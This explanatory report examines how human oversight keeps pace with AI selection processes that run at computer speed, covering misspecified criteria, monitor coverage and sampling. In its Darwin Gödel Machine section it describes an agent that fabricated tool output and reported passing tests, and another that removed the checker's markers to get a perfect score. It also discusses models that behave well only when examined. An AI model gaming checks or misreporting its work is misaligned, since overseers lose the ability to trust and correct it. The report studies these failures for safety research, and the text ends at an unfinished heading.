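# Human participation in selection processes that run at computer speed

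## What a selection process is and where people can enter it

A selection process is a repeated cycle that makes many candidates, scores them, keeps some, and builds the next round from those. Plant and animal breeders have long worked this way, with a season or a lifetime between rounds. Computers now run the same cycle on programs, mathematical proofs, artificial intelligence (AI) models and research ideas, and a round may take seconds. People still write the standard used for scoring, look at some of the candidates, and can halt the run. But they deliberate about as fast as they always did, so by the time a person judges a candidate, it may already have shaped many later rounds.

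In this report, a candidate is an item considered for the next round, and a generation is one cycle of making and scoring candidates and keeping some of them. The criterion is the standard for scoring, and the evaluator is whatever applies it, whether a person, a suite of automatic tests or another model. Selection speed is the number of candidates an evaluator judges, or of generations the process completes, per unit of time.

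### Two generations of a sorting program

Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts lists of whole numbers faster than the current one. The criterion is that the fastest candidate that sorts every test list correctly wins. The evaluator is a suite of 1,000 test lists, each holding a few hundred different numbers between 1 and 10,000. The current program sorts the whole suite in 100 milliseconds.

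In the first generation, a language model writes six altered versions of the program. The process discards two that return lists out of order. The other four take 130, 95, 80 and 60 milliseconds, and the process keeps only the two fastest.

In the second generation, the language model writes three new versions of each survivor. Five of the six fail or improve only slightly, and the best of them takes 50 milliseconds. The sixth sets up a row of 10,000 boxes, ticks the box for each number in the list, and reads off the ticked boxes in order, which takes 9 milliseconds. But it loses repeated numbers. If a list contains 42 twice, both tick the same box, and 42 comes out once. No test list repeats a number, so the program passes every test. The process keeps it and the 50-millisecond program, and half of the third generation descends from it. Those descendants beat all the other programs, and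 a round or two later the whole population has the fault.

The engineer's criterion was misspecified, meaning that its best-scoring candidates were not the ones people wanted. A competent person reading the sixth program would probably spot the problem in a minute or two. If each generation takes ten seconds, the process will have run another six to twelve generations by then.

### The same steps in AI development

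Evolutionary search over code follows the example closely. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems in which AI proposes changes to programs, evaluates them and builds on the successes. They also cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the candidates are AI agents that rewrite their own code. Another of their cases is the search that produced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. Roughly 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours, trying different formulations, sharing partial findings and building on the promising ones. They then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The search alone took about 880,000 agent-hours. A person watching one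 agent at a time, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 440 years to watch it all.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, the candidates are often answers. The model produces several answers to the same question, an evaluator scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training preserves this tendency in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, rather than preserving any single answer.

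The release of AI models follows the same outline, but each generation takes months. A developer trains several versions, tests them, releases one and copies it onto thousands of machines. The next model may start from the released model's weights or from the recipe that produced it, and systems that inherit the same behaviour this way form a lineage. The selection criterion, which nobody has written down in full, is a mixture of test scores, cost and what customers will pay for.

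The analogy is loosest for gradient descent, the procedure that does most of the work in training. Gradient descent does not choose among many models. It takes one model, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $L$ the error and $\eta$ the step size. The process has no rivals and discards nothing, so there is no winner for a person to approve each round. People can still choose the measure of error and the training data, and can inspect the model at intervals. Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case, since it compares several answers and then uses a gradient step to adjust the one model that gave them.

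Lo and Zhao keep the two kinds of change apart in a mathematical model. A population faces a new environment in which the best behaviour is a number $p$. A few individuals already behave that way, and the rest start from an outdated value. Selection enlarges the share of the well-adapted few. Learning instead changes the behaviour $f$ of the others, closing a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the gap in each generation. Search adds a further step: the system generates $n$ variants of itself, an evaluator picks the best, and learning starts from there. The gap then shrinks according to

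$$f_t - p = (1-\lambda)(1-\rho U)(f_{t-1} - p)$$

where $U$ is the largest of $n$ random draws between 0 and 1, and $\rho$ is the most that a single variant can achieve. The factor with $\lambda$ represents training, and the factor with $\rho U$ represents making, scoring and keeping.

If nobody in the population starts with the right behaviour, selection among fixed behaviours never produces it (the model leaves out mutation), but learning does. Learning also speeds up adaptation. In a worked example where one individual in 10,000 started out well adapted, selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the loss from maladapted behaviour. Selection with learning took 22, and adding search with one variant per generation reduced that to 6.2. This last gain reflects the model's assumption that every variant moves the right way, since with a single variant there is nothing to choose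 among. Choosing the best of ten variants reduced the time further, to 3.9 generations.

### Where a person can enter

People can act on a selection process at seven points, and these differ a good deal in how often they call for a decision.

| Point of entry | In the sorting example | How often a decision falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the criterion | The engineer decides that the fastest correct program wins, and picks the test lists | Once a run, plus revisions |
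| Judging candidates | The engineer reads each program and scores it | Once per candidate |
| Training an evaluator | The engineer grades a few hundred programs, and a model learns to grade the rest | Before the run, and whenever the model needs correcting |
| Approving what the process keeps | The engineer signs off on the two survivors | Once per generation |
| Setting the pace | The engineer allows one generation an hour | Once a run, plus revisions |
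| Stopping the run | The engineer halts everything on noticing lost data | At any moment, if someone is watching |
| Deciding what may be copied | The engineer decides whether the winner goes into the company's products | Once per release |

Judging and approving are the two points of entry whose workload grows in step with selection speed. People usually reduce this workload by training an evaluator to score in their place. When the evaluator is a model trained on human judgements, it is called a reward model. People can decide what may be copied only in a breeder setting, where they set the criterion and control which systems multiply. In an ecosystem setting, systems spread or die out in an open environment and nobody chooses. Lo and Zhao want human oversight of self-improving AI to include the ability to reject unsafe modifications, redirect development and intervene when behaviour drifts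 from what people intended. These abilities correspond roughly to approving, resetting the criterion and stopping.

Writers on automation describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle of decision and action. A person in the loop has to act before the process can continue. A person on the loop watches a process that runs by itself, and can step in. When people are out of the loop, the process runs without waiting for anyone, and no one is in a position to step in. If the engineer has to approve each pair of survivors and goes to lunch, the run waits, but if the engineer is only monitoring, the run continues for several hundred generations unwatched. The labels fit points of entry better than whole systems, because the same engineer can be in the loop for releases and out of it for every generation that leads up to one.

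### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Concern about the mismatch between human and computer speeds dates from the early years of computing. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*. He argued that people may be unable to interfere with a machine even though they built it. He granted that they can eventually understand any machine they make, but they may not understand it before it finishes its task, so their criticism comes long after it could help. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but brakes only after the car has hit it. Because human action is slow, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified".

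Wiener had in mind programs that played checkers. A simple program gave fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. A learning program stopped from time to time to review the record of past games and work out which weights would have best fitted the won games. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had written it. He thought the technique left the designer without a working understanding of many of the steps by which the program chose its moves.

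Wiener also distinguished being able to stop a machine from knowing when to stop it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because the brain receives no signals about where the limbs are. An operator with a working off-switch can similarly lack the information needed to know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns only from the pile of unsaleable bottles that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He had been giving similar warnings for a decade. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes a 1949 draft for *The New York Times*, which the paper did not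 run, predicting that machines would do what people ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do".

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a checkers program that learned, answered in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction (quoted on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He held to this view. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later attitude an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. In the same comments, he credited the computer with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, which was Wiener's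 premise.

The two claims are compatible, at least for selection processes. In the sorting example, the engineer asked for speed on those lists and got it, so everything that came out had, in Samuel's sense, been put in. The engineer would still have discovered the mistake too late. Samuel's argument concerns where a machine's purposes come from and who should answer for them, while Wiener's concerns whether anyone can correct a mistaken purpose in time. Wiener's point matters more for human participation, and Samuel's reply does not address it.

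### What makes participation meaningful

A person can hold one of the seven positions and contribute nothing. The fullest attempt to say what else is needed is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what the phrase required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but controls nothing of importance. Causal power is also not enough if the person cannot respond properly under the circumstances or misjudges what the system can do.

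The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account from a single mind to a chain of people and machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but was later found to be responding to snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The sorting run fails in the same way. The engineer's reason was to get all the data back in order, but the process responded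 to something that merely coincided with this on 1,000 lists.

Tracing requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who meets two requirements. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The condition is not met if different people each meet only one requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon.

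Neither condition requires a person to be close to the action. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human operator decide on each attack shortly before it happens. A different view is that a commander who has followed proper targeting procedures beforehand has enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control well ahead of time, though they doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding they would need. If they are right, an engineer who carefully chooses the criterion for a fast selection process and then leaves may have more control over a million candidates than a colleague who clicks "approve" on every one. Their conditions do not guarantee good results, since a system under full human control can still serve a bad end. They also leave open whose reasons a system should track, and an engineer, a customer and a regulator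 may want different things from the same run.

The conditions are demanding to apply as they stand, and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, was still working to remove an ambiguity so that designers could use them. For a particular person at a particular point of entry, four tests capture most of what matters:

- Does the person have the information to tell a good choice from a bad one? This is the understanding that tracing calls for, and what Wiener's ataxia patient lacks.
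- Does the person have the time to use that information before the choice takes effect? Here the source is mainly Wiener. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven touch on speed but do not make it a condition.
- Does the person have the authority to act on the judgement, and know that the responsibility is theirs? Tracing again, in its second half.
- Would a different choice have changed the result? This is the counterfactual in tracking, with the person's decision as the thing that varies.

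An engineer who sees only a table of running times and has twenty seconds to approve each pair of survivors fails the tests of information and time, whatever their job title. The fourth test is harder to pass in a selection process than in a one-off decision, because the process keeps producing new candidates. Suppose the engineer reads the tick-box program in the second generation, understands it, and throws it out. The test lists still contain no repeated numbers, so the next program of the same kind that the language model writes will also beat every rival. Unless the engineer catches that one too, the run will end as it would have without the first rejection. Adding a few lists with repeated numbers to the test suite would have changed the outcome.

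## Why faster selection makes a wrong criterion more costly

Adding those lists would have worked because it would have changed the criterion. With a faster computer, the tick-box program would still have won in the second generation, only sooner. Lo and Zhao prove this more generally. In their model, extra search raises a system's score at the same rate whether or not the score measures what people want. This is the main argument for involving people in the selection, although it is stronger in some cases than in others.

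### Growth rate and growth regret

The number $p$ that a population has to match in the model is a probability. In each generation the environment takes one of two states, and every individual chooses between two actions, $a$ and $b$, without knowing which state is coming. Action $a$ succeeds with probability $p$, and otherwise $b$ does. Individuals that chose the successful action leave $m$ offspring each, and the others leave none. All members of a lineage inherit the same behaviour $f$, the probability of choosing $a$, so a large lineage multiplies by $mf$ when $a$ succeeds and by $m(1-f)$ when $b$ does. Its growth rate is the expected logarithm of this factor:

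$$I_p(f) = \log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

The growth rate is highest when $f = p$. A lineage that always bets on the likelier action dies out the first time the other one succeeds, so it does best to split its members in proportion to the odds. Growth regret is the shortfall from that best rate, $I_p(p)$ minus $I_p(f)$. The terms in $m$ cancel, which leaves

$$R_p(f) = p\log(p/f) + (1-p)\log\bigl((1-p)/(1-f)\bigr)$$

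Information theorists call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it also measures what a gambler loses by betting on the wrong odds. It is zero when $f = p$ and positive otherwise. Near the optimum, it rises with the square of the error, so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss. If $p$ is 0.9, a lineage at 0.8 has a regret of 0.0367, so it grows about 3.6% less per generation than it could. At 0.89, the regret is 0.000525, or about 0.05% per generation.

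Lo and Zhao treat growth regret as the counterpart of the gap between an AI system's actual and best possible performance. Because their model reduces an AI system to a single number between 0 and 1, it can show how speed and error interact, but not how large either is in practice.

### What extra search buys

In the paper's terms, selection among fixed behaviours is Darwinian evolution. Adding inherited learning makes it Lamarckian, and adding search makes it agent-directed, because the system itself sets how many variants to try. In the worked example, the optimum shifts from 0.4 to 0.6. Learning closes a tenth of the gap in each generation, and a single variant can close at most half of it.

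| Mechanism | Long-run rate at which regret falls, per generation | Generations to reach 1% of initial regret |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 0.82 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 5 variants | 1.30 | 4.1 |
| Agent-directed, 20 variants | 1.51 | about 3.7 |

Trying more variants per generation brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from one variant to twenty saves about two and a half generations, but the evaluator has to score about 74 candidates instead of about six. Because no variant can close more than half the gap, the rate cannot exceed 1.60, however many variants the system tries.

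Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each candidate. Adding variants always increases speed, but a developer who pays for each one should stop at some point. Lo and Zhao show that the best number of variants stays the same or falls as variants become more expensive. If a variant costs a twentieth as much as a generation of learning, five variants give the lowest total cost with these settings. Scoring candidates by human judgement is usually very expensive, so a developer who relies on it has a reason to search less or to have a machine do the scoring.

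### A search aimed at the wrong target

All these figures are for an evaluator that always picks the variant nearest the true optimum. Theorem 5 in Lo and Zhao covers an evaluator that instead favours behaviour close to some other value, $\tilde p$. Learning also moves behaviour toward $\tilde p$. The number of offspring still depends on the real environment, where $p$ is best.

Under a wrong evaluator, the gap to the target shrinks by the same equation as in the original model, with $\tilde p$ in place of $p$. The true optimum does not appear in that equation, so measured regret, $R_{\tilde p}(f)$, falls at the same long-run rate as under a correct evaluator, and extra variants still make it fall faster. A person who sees only the scores therefore cannot tell a misdirected run from a sound one.

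True performance, meanwhile, levels off below the best possible. The system's behaviour converges on $\tilde p$, so its true regret settles at $R_p(\tilde p)$, which is above zero whenever $\tilde p$ differs from $p$. More search gets the system to that level sooner but doesn't lower it.

The population as a whole can still recover, because it also contains a small lineage that behaved correctly from the start. In the long run, that lineage's log growth is higher by $R_p(\tilde p)$ per generation, whatever the evaluator reports, so the misdirected lineage's share eventually shrinks roughly like $e^{-R_p(\tilde p)\,t}$. The population's average error shrinks with that share. Regret scales with the square of the error, so it falls at twice the rate, $2R_p(\tilde p)$.

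If the true optimum is 0.9 and the target is 0.8, the population's regret halves about every $\ln 2/(2 \times 0.0367) \approx 9.4$ generations. With a target of 0.89, it halves about every 660 generations. At the table's rate for one variant, measured regret halves in less than one generation. Real-world selection corrects the better target more slowly because a lineage that is only slightly wrong competes only slightly worse.

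Those half-lives apply once the well-adapted lineage dominates. If it starts as one individual in 10,000 and the rest sit at the wrong target, it needs around 250 generations to reach half the population when that target is 0.8, and around 17,500 when it is 0.89. But the lineage grows at the best possible rate throughout, so the population is never more than 10,000 times smaller than if everyone had behaved correctly from the start. Without the lineage, the shortfall compounds indefinitely.

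In many engineered selection processes, the well-adapted lineage would not survive, because the evaluator alone determines what the process keeps. If perfect behavior is 0.9 but the evaluator's target is 0.8, any candidate closer to 0.8 displaces one that behaves perfectly. This happened in the sorting run, where descendants of the tick-box program crowded out the sound ones. Nothing inside such a process can correct a wrong criterion, so someone outside has to notice it.

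The model also optimistically assumes that the real environment acts in every generation. A search over programs may complete thousands of generations before anyone uses the result. If real consequences came only with twice-yearly releases, 660 rounds of correction would take 330 years.

### When speed itself does harm

In Theorem 5, the system ends with the same error at any speed, so the theorem does not quite establish that speed makes a wrong criterion worse. Whether reaching that error sooner is harmful depends on where the system starts. Suppose the optimum is 0.9 and the target is 0.8. A system that starts at 0.5 cuts its true regret from 0.368 to 0.037, and a fast search does better than a slow one throughout. If the system starts at 0.85, its true regret more than triples, from 0.011 to 0.037, and a faster search makes this happen sooner.

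When the optimum lies between the starting point and the target, the system first improves and then gets worse. With a start of 0.5, an optimum of 0.9 and a target of 0.97, it finishes with a regret of 0.053. Ideally someone would stop it at the optimum. With the learning and search settings of the worked example, it gets there after about 18 generations by learning alone, but after about five if it also tries one variant per generation.

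Speed can also make the error larger, which the theorem leaves out because it fixes the target in advance. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Passing 1,000 tests is good evidence that a program engineers wrote in the ordinary way is correct, but it is weaker evidence for a program that a search picked out of thousands for passing them quickly. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 outscores every sound rival by exploiting a gap in the tests. A search through 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of including one, a search through 10,000 has about a 63% chance, and a search through 100,000 is almost certain to include one. Similarly, Lo and Zhao note that stronger optimisation against a reward model can widen the gap between measured reward and true quality.

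### A perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine

An experiment with self-modifying agents produced a candidate of this kind. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, adapted the Gödel machine, an older theoretical idea for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each rewritten agent on a coding benchmark. This makes the method practical, but also entirely dependent on the benchmark.

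A run begins with one coding agent, a program that gives a language model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The language model never changes. In each round, the process picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The child then takes the benchmark, starting with ten tasks and continuing to more if it does well. Any child that still runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent, and every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

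After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, up from 20% at the start. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without the archive, or with a fixed agent making the modifications, did worse. The best SWE-bench agent's lineage includes two drops in score, so a process that kept only the top scorer would have ended it.

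In these runs, the criterion seems to have tracked real skill. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's result, even though that run never used Polyglot for scoring.

In another experiment, when inputs were very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without running anything, and reported that all the tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues ran the process for 150 rounds to fix this. Their code put special markers in the log whenever an agent actually used a tool, and the checker counted a fabrication if those markers also appeared in the model's own text. The top score was 2.

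Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried various remedies, such as deleting fabricated tool use from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers the checker looked for, against instructions, so the checker had nothing to detect, but the fabrication problem remained. The code change looks like routine cleanup, with a comment about using a structured format instead of text markers, so a hurried reviewer could easily have approved it.

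Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and cheating was more frequent without this precaution. Agent 114's cheating was discovered through its code changes, which the archive preserves for every agent, and could not have been discovered from its score. The archive also still held agent 96, so a person could go back to it. The archive thus protects the kind of lineage on which correction in Theorem 5 depends. But the flawed score was the only feedback inside the loop, and it ranked agent 114 first.

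This is a single case from a test that used three tasks per agent, and Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. But they warn that self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety. In their design, people wrote the criterion and the rules for choosing parents, and the agents could not change either. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two systems that give agents more latitude, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which agents can edit the procedure for making modifications.

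### Where the checker is exact

The case for human participation should be weakest where the criterion is exact. Proof checking comes close, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. The largest example so far is the Navier–Stokes run, which used 10,000 agents and 88 hours of search. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), work on the problem involved 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) of output. Nobody could have graded this material as it appeared, but nobody needed to, because Lean would have rejected a faulty proof.

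People shaped the run in other ways. On 1 September, researchers at OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and set their agents to work on all the open ones. They gave some groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that required proving that the flow stays smooth, and other groups the versions that required disproving it. They also included some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to work from. Later they used another AI tool to gather the most useful insights from each group and share them, and the group that found the proof had received this guidance.

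These few decisions, made over several days, were all about where to search. They committed a lot of money. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), an OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

People also have to supply the formal statement. Lean certifies that a proof establishes a statement written in Lean, but as Quanta Magazine points out, humans must still make sure that this is the statement mathematicians set out to prove. For Navier–Stokes, people had done much of that work beforehand. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, where experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. OpenAI took its Navier–Stokes statement from this collection and changed only technical details such as notation.

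Through such review, contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 statements that did not capture the intended problem. Some were mistranslated into Lean, while others came from texts that left a convention unstated or contained an error.

An AI prover can exploit a faulty statement much as the sorting search exploited the test lists. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that an AI system called Aristotle solved number 124 by using a weaker formulation than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed the fault until the trivial proof appeared. *Formal Conjectures* gives a milder account, in which the formal statement contained an unintended extra assumption but Aristotle's proof did not rely on it.

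Fast search can also help people repair a criterion, provided that someone examines the winning results before building on them. The maintainers of the collection regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on its statements, trying both to prove and to disprove them. When people inspect the results, they mostly find errors in the statements.

There are ambiguities that no prover can resolve. Erdős's problem 728 was vague as posted. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how an AI-generated proof settled one reading of it, though nobody was sure that reading was the intended one. Participants in an online forum then worked out which version to treat as the problem, and the AI extended its argument to cover that version. Across a wider set of Erdős problems, Google DeepMind judged only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions "meaningfully correct". *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents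 this as the gap that a complete Lean proof closes. A Lean proof rules out faulty reasoning, but not the possibility that someone proved the wrong statement.

Correctness is also only part of what mathematicians value, and Lean does not test whether a proof explains anything. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked with AI models on related equations and obtained a proof that passed Lean's check. In the statement announcing his results, quoted in Quanta Magazine, he called the first AI-generated proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read".

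### Whether people's answers are replaceable

For problem 728, the missing information was what people had meant, and a common argument for permanent human participation generalises from cases like this. The argument is that something is a human value only if people hold it. If nobody would endorse what a system does, even with good information, plenty of time and no pressure, then by definition the system is not acting on human values. AI may come to know more than people about physics or programming, but people are the source of information about what they value.

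People do not always report accurately. They give different answers when rushed or when the wording changes, and they sometimes disown an answer when asked about it later. The argument still holds, because it is about where the information comes from, however hard it may be to extract. People might give better answers after deliberating together, or an AI could draft principles from their answers and let them criticise the draft.

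The main objection is that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that predicts such systems well could work out what the committee would say and treat that as its feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the meeting adds only delay. Prediction would suit a fast selection process, since a predicted committee could judge a million candidates. It might also be safer in one respect, because an AI can flatter or mislead real committee members. Zhang and colleagues, whose system judges its own modifications without any person, list models trained to judge preferences as a possible way to bring people back in. They note that this and the alternatives raise problems of scale, reliability and keeping up with changing values.

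Checking whether the predictions are accurate requires answers from real people, and more of them later, because values change. A system might also predict faithfully while people are testing it and differently afterwards. But if the checks keep coming out well, people need to answer only a sample of the questions, and the dispute is then about how large the sample should be and which questions it should include.

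Human answers are more useful on the candidates that the process is about to keep than on a random sample, because a search through many candidates favours the ones that a predictor of human judgement overrates. Suppose the predictor badly overrates one candidate in 1,000 and is right about the rest. A random check of 100 candidates would probably find no fault. But if the process keeps only the top-scoring one in 1,000, every candidate it keeps could be a mistake. Small, consistent errors are a separate problem, since they resemble the target of 0.89, which real consequences take hundreds of generations to correct.

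Better prediction also does not determine which answer to predict. A person's snap judgement may differ from the view they would reach after a week of argument. One proposal is to learn a notion of human values that is robust to such inconsistency, but someone has to decide what counts as robust, which is part of setting the criterion. A predicted verdict also does not settle who is responsible. The tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven requires an actual person, which even a perfect forecast of a committee's vote does not provide.

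## What happens to oversight as selection speeds up

When people check only part of what a process produces, oversight depends on the share of candidates they examine and how soon they can act on what they find. As selection speeds up, that share falls in proportion, and the damage a fault does before anyone responds can grow exponentially.

### Coverage

Suppose a process makes 10,000 candidates an hour, and ten reviewers spend five minutes on each one they examine. Together they examine 120 an hour, or 1.2% of the candidates. If the process runs ten times faster and nothing else changes, that share drops to 0.12%. Examining every candidate would take about 833 reviewers at the original speed and 8,333 at the higher one.

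Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as $V \times L \le C$, where $V$ is the number of items that need review in a period, $L$ the reviewer time each one requires, and $C$ the reviewer time available. When $V \times L$ exceeds $C$, an institution either leaves some items unreviewed or reviews each less thoroughly. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that after promotions that cut the hours allowed per application, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. The ten reviewers could keep their coverage at 1.2% after the tenfold speed-up by spending 30 seconds on each candidate, but a competent reader needs a minute or two to spot the fault in the tick-box program.

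Coverage inside AI companies is far lower than in the illustration. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what developers have disclosed about monitoring the AI agents that do their internal research and engineering. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of them. At that pace, reading one week's transcripts would take at least 19,000 years. At OpenAI, the monitoring system escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding runs for review. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports tens of millions of runs over five months and about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of which came from OpenAI's deliberate tests.

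Most of these transcripts record ordinary work rather than candidates in a selection process. People mainly read the ones a monitor has flagged, so they see more of the trouble than the percentages suggest. But people can read a finished result without knowing how it was produced. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that checking only the outputs misses errors.

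Software teams also have more work to review. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the productivity gain, but reviewers still have to read those lines. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the vendor Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, and the average change was 154% larger, which together imply about five times as much code to review. Review time rose by only 91%, and bug counts by 9%. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the size and volume of AI-written changes strain their attention and lead to shallow or missed review.

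### What a clean sample proves

People can learn a good deal from a sample when they cannot examine everything. Suppose the ten reviewers pick their 120 candidates at random and find nothing wrong. If a fraction $p$ of all candidates were faulty, the chance of a clean sample would be $(1-p)^{120}$. That chance is 5% when $p$ is about 2.5%, so at 95% confidence the fault rate could still be as high as 2.5%. For $n$ clean reviews, the limit is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Drug safety specialists use this "rule of three" when a trial turns up no cases of a suspected side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators require it.

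The rule does not depend on the total number of candidates. At ten times the speed, 120 clean reviews still bound the fault rate at 2.5%, although that now allows up to 2,500 faulty candidates an hour instead of 250. Sampling therefore copes with speed better than full review. People lose track of particular candidates but can still estimate how common a fault is.

That estimate does little to detect rare faults. If one candidate in 10,000 is faulty, a sample of 120 has a 1.2% chance of including it. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 requires reviewing 30,000 candidates without finding a fault, which would take the ten reviewers 250 hours each. A single faulty candidate can be enough for the process to select the fault, if the criterion happens to reward it.

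The rule also assumes that the fault rate stays the same while reviewers work, but a fault that scores well spreads. Suppose a faulty lineage starts as one candidate in 10,000 and, while it is rare, doubles its share every ten minutes. Reviewers who check two random candidates a minute can expect to have found one faulty candidate after about 85 minutes, when the lineage is about 3% of the population. If the lineage doubles every minute, they can expect to have found one after 12 minutes, when its share is nearly 30%. The share at that point is roughly the lineage's growth rate divided by the number of reviews per minute, so it rises almost in proportion to selection speed.

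Deliberately hidden faults also undermine the rule, because it works only if reviewers recognise a fault when they see one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the ten reviewers recognise only half the faults they look at, their clean sample limits the rate to 5% instead of 2.5%. If they recognise one in ten, the limit is 25%, and if they recognise none, there is no limit. Candidates like Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose cheating looked like routine cleanup in the code, lower the recognition rate. A candidate that behaves well whenever someone examines it could pass any number of reviews.

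An organisation can measure how often its reviewers recognise faults by planting some. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to do this and to report how many planted flaws get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration already tests its airport staff by projecting fake images of weapons onto their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the tester already knows. Apollo Research has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The tests also cover only the kinds of flaw that somebody has thought of.

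### How much of the choice a person makes

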